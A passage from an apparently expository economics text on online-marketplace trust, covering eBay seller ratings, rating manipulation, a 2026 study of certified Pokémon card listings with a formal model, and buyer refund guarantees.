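Leniency raises b, because poor service earns nearly the same mark as good service. Bunched ratings alone do not prove leniency, though. After the 2008 reform, the worst 5 per cent of eBay sellers rose from 4.35 stars to 4.53, which narrowed the range of scores further, but Klein and colleagues attribute the rise to better service. The remaining differences matter only if buyers can see them. An earlier version of Cabral and Hortacsu's study found that a seller's percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display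 it in 2003. Before that, buyers would have had to calculate it themselves.

A seller with a bad record can also register again under a new name, which raises b just as deleting bad marks does. Cabral and Hortacsu (2004) found in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* that sellers with worse records were more likely to leave, and suggested that some returned with new identities. Buyers can protect themselves only by treating everyone without a record as a possible returning cheat. Cheating gains 20 in the running example, so opportunists will cheat and start again unless newcomers expect to lose at least 20 in total before they earn a good name.

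If buyers withheld 2.8 per sale from sellers with new names, as the postcard buyers did, a newcomer would need more than seven sales to lose that much. Honest newcomers face the same discount. A marketplace could spare them by checking identities to stop anyone returning under a new name. It could instead charge everyone an entry fee, which would deter returning cheats, but honest newcomers would pay it too. When Resnick and colleagues wrote, eBay did neither, and a seller could register again for free, losing only his score.

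A trader can earn good ratings without selling anything of value. Cabral and Hortacsu noted that a trader's eBay score counted ratings received as a buyer as well as a seller, so he could build up a record by making purchases. Bolton and Ockenfels add that people may rate their friends well and their competitors badly. Ratings from friends raise b, and ratings from competitors lower a.

The postcard experiment shows how easily someone could plant a rating. The researchers gave their new sellers a bad reputation by buying from them under invented identities and leaving complaints. The invented buyers had no history of their own, and nobody seems to have noticed.

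The reliability of ratings depends on the price of a false one. Suppose a seller buys his own goods through an accomplice and loses only a commission of 10 per cent. Each false rating then costs him 3.5 in the running example. A cheat gains 35 from one trusting buyer, so he could buy nine false ratings for a single fraud and still make a profit. He could afford many more if the score persuades several buyers before the first complaint appears. Güth and Kliemt worried about a slower version, in which a seller builds up a genuine record with many small sales and then uses it for one "big kill". They suggested weighting each rating by the value of the sale, which would make a record of cheap sales useless for selling something expensive and raise the cost of each false rating.

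### Certified cards

A certificate can replace a seller's record when the buyer is mainly worried about the item's quality. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (Kido and Ohtsubo, 2026) compares the two in the market for Pokémon trading cards on eBay. A card's value depends on its condition, which buyers cannot judge from a listing. Sellers can pay a grading company to grade the card from 1 to 10. They can also describe it as "near mint" themselves for free, or say nothing about its condition.

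Kido and Ohtsubo collected 960,029 fixed-price listings from 60,386 sellers between June and December 2025. Sellers had paid for certification in 4 per cent of the listings, graded the card themselves in 33 per cent, and made no claim in the other 63 per cent. For each listing, Kido and Ohtsubo also found the card's market price and combined the seller's feedback score and percentage of positive ratings into one measure of reputation.

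Sellers with better reputations relied more on their own claims about a card and less on certificates. Sellers were more likely to have valuable cards certified and to grade cheap ones themselves. A one-point increase in reputation, slightly less than the typical spread between sellers, raised the price at which certification became common by about 27 per cent.

Reputation affected prices only when the seller made a claim about the card. For cards without a claim, sellers with better reputations asked roughly the same prices as others. For cards that sellers had graded themselves, each extra point of reputation went with a selling price about 8 per cent higher. The data show that buyers believed reputable sellers more, but not whether those sellers were more truthful, because Kido and Ohtsubo could not see the cards' true condition.

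#### When a seller's own word is enough

Their model explains this pattern by what a false claim costs. A good card is worth V to buyers and a bad one nothing. A share π₀ of cards is good, and a card without a claim sells for its average value, π₀V. If a seller falsely calls a bad card good, buyers find out and he loses φρ in future business, where ρ is his reputation on a scale from 0 to 1 and φ is the loss at full reputation. When buyers believe the claim, lying earns him V − φρ and saying nothing earns him π₀V. He therefore tells the truth as long as

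V < φρ/(1 − π₀).

Below this bound, a seller's reputation is worth more to him than the profit from one lie. A certificate costs c, and bad cards cannot obtain one. Certification becomes the better choice for the owner of a good card when

V > φρ/(1 − π₀) + c/(1 − π₀).

Kido and Ohtsubo illustrate the model with π₀ = 0.3, φ = 0.5 and c = 0.2. At full reputation the bound is 0.5/0.7 = 0.714. Certification adds 0.2/0.7 = 0.286, so certification takes over at exactly 1. Multiplying every amount of money by 70 puts the figures on the scale of the running example, where a certificate costs 14 and a lie costs the most reputable seller 35.

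| Seller's reputation | His own claim is reliable for cards worth up to | He pays for a certificate for good cards worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 |
| Half | 25 | 45 |
| Full | 50 | 70 |

Between the two limits, buyers partly believe the seller's claim. If the card is worth 60 and the seller has full reputation, buyers put the chance that his claim is true at 88 per cent and pay 53. At that price the owner of a bad card is indifferent between lying, which earns him 53 − 35 = 18, and saying nothing, which earns him 0.3 × 60 = 18. About 6 per cent of bad cards carry a false claim, which makes the buyers' estimate correct. The owner of a good card accepts 53, because a certificate would leave him with only 46. If the card were worth 100, he would buy the certificate and keep 86, because his claim alone would bring in only 65.

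The reliable range exists because a more valuable card makes lying more profitable, but the penalty depends on the seller's reputation, not on the card's value. The model assumes that buyers always detect a false claim. If they detected only half of false claims, the most reputable seller's word would be reliable only up to 25. Silence and retaliation in the rating system would therefore push sellers towards certificates.

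#### How certificates help newcomers

Certificates can also help a seller build a reputation. In an extension of the model, each sale of a good card raises a seller's reputation, and each false claim lowers it by the same amount. If a seller of cards worth 35 cannot get them certified and has less than a fifth of full reputation, he makes false claims so often that his reputation falls to zero. He does this because buyers hardly believe him and he has little left to lose by lying.

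If the seller can buy certificates for 14, he buys them for his good cards and says nothing about the bad ones. His reputation then grows with every certified sale. Once it reaches 30 per cent of the maximum, he relies on his own word instead, and his reputation continues to grow. Kido and Ohtsubo looked at each seller at one point in time, so they could not test whether real sellers follow this path. They cite earlier studies in which certification was most valuable to sellers without an established reputation, which is consistent with this pattern.

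#### A result the model does not explain

The model implies that reputation should not affect the price of a certified card, because the certificate already establishes its quality. But in the data, one more point of reputation was associated with asking prices about 9 per cent lower and selling prices about 7 per cent lower for certified cards.

Kido and Ohtsubo suggest that reputable sellers of certified cards aim for volume, accepting smaller margins and selling a larger share of their listings, while sellers with weak reputations ask more and sell less. Expected profit per listing is roughly the same for both. If they are right, reputation still helps to sell a certified card, but the benefit is faster sales rather than higher prices. The explanation fits the data, but they devised it after seeing the result. They also compared different sellers at one time, so other differences between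 large and small dealers could also explain the pattern.

Earlier studies summarised by Resnick and colleagues found a similar pattern among buyers. Negative ratings made sports cards harder to sell unless a professional had graded them, and a good reputation raised comic book prices mainly when the comics were ungraded. Buyers in these markets seem to have worried more about condition than about delivery, since grading does not stop a cheat from advertising a graded card and never sending it.

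### Refunds from the marketplace

A buyer guarantee covers that danger and reduces the extra amount buyers will pay for a good reputation. Suppose an established seller delivers 98 per cent of the time and a newcomer 90 per cent. Without a guarantee, a buyer would pay up to 49 to the established seller and 45 to the newcomer for an item worth 50. If the marketplace refunds four in five cheated buyers, she would pay up to 49.8 and 48.9, so the established seller's advantage shrinks from 4 to less than 1. Kido and Ohtsubo cite a 2016 study of eBay by Xiang Hui and colleagues as evidence that institutional protection can substitute for reputation in this way.

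The guarantee helps honest newcomers, but it also weakens the established seller's incentive to stay honest. Whether it makes up for that loss depends on who pays the refunds.

Suppose 60 per cent of sellers are honest and the marketplace refunds every cheated buyer. Buyers can no longer lose, so they buy from anyone and have no reason to check ratings. The refunds cost the marketplace an average of 0.4 × 35 = 14 per sale. If it recovers this through a commission on every sale, an honest seller ends with 36, only 1 more than he would have without trading. A cheat ends with 56. As more cheats arrive, the commission has to rise. When the honest share falls below 57 per cent, the commission exceeds 15 and honest sellers leave because they would do better not to trade.

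If the marketplace makes the seller pay the refund, the guarantee works like a court that orders cheats to repay. Opportunists deliver once a cheat has to repay more than four times in seven. A marketplace can collect more easily than a court when it handles the payment. On Amazon, for example, buyers of used books paid the marketplace rather than the seller, so it could in principle hold the money until the parcel arrived.

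Buyers can abuse such a guarantee by falsely claiming that nothing came. If one honest seller in ten has to pay a refund this way, the marketplace must make cheats repay more than 67 per cent of the time instead of 57 per cent. Records help here too, because past complaints against a seller and a buyer's past claims are evidence about who is telling the truth. A guarantee that the seller pays for therefore works better with good records, even though the guarantee lowers the premium that buyers pay for them.

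### Whether trusted markets stop checking

Güth and Kliemt predicted that careless buyers would let cheating spread on eBay. The prediction is most convincing for checks that cost money. In the early 2000s, for instance, eBay buyers could pay someone to hold the money until the parcel arrived, but few did. If 99 per cent of sellers deliver, this service saves a buyer on average only 0.35 on a payment of 35, so even a small fee is too much. On a payment of 3,500 it would save her 35. Güth and Kliemt therefore expected expensive sales to depend on guarantees. They expected eBay to become at most a worldwide flea market.

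Checking a seller's score takes almost no effort, and buyers still do it. In the 2025 card data, each extra point of reputation raised the odds of a sale at a given price by more than half. The early buyers who overlooked one or two complaints were not necessarily careless, since those sellers were still worth the risk.

The predicted decline had not appeared in the period Klein and colleagues studied, when buyers' satisfaction rose. But eBay had changed its rules in the meantime, so this is not a clean test. Güth and Kliemt expected that eBay would have to become "knave proof" to survive, and the reforms of 2007 and 2008 were steps in that direction. The marketplace gains from every later sale, so it has a reason to maintain the checks that no single buyer would pay for.

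### Substitutes in one sale, complements in a market

Ratings, certificates and guarantees cover different risks across a whole market, but for a single item they often substitute for one another. A buyer who trusts the certificate cares less about the seller's rating, and a buyer who expects a refund for a bad item cares less about both.

| | The seller never sends the item | The item is worse than he said | The seller has no record |
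|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Deter him if he wants to keep selling under that name | Deter him if buyers notice and report it | No help |
| Certificate | No help | Settles the question if the item is worth the fee | Helps, and may let him build a record |
| Refund at the seller's expense | Deters him if the marketplace can collect | Deters him if the buyer can prove it | Helps at once |

The weakest combination is a refund that the marketplace pays from its own funds and ratings that buyers have no need to read, because neither punishes a seller who cheats. The card market suggests a better combination, in which newcomers and owners of valuable items pay for certificates and established sellers of cheap items rely on their reputations. Someone selling a single used book has no reputation to lose, and a certificate would cost too much for an item worth 50. His buyer depends almost entirely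 on the marketplace's ability to take the money back from him.
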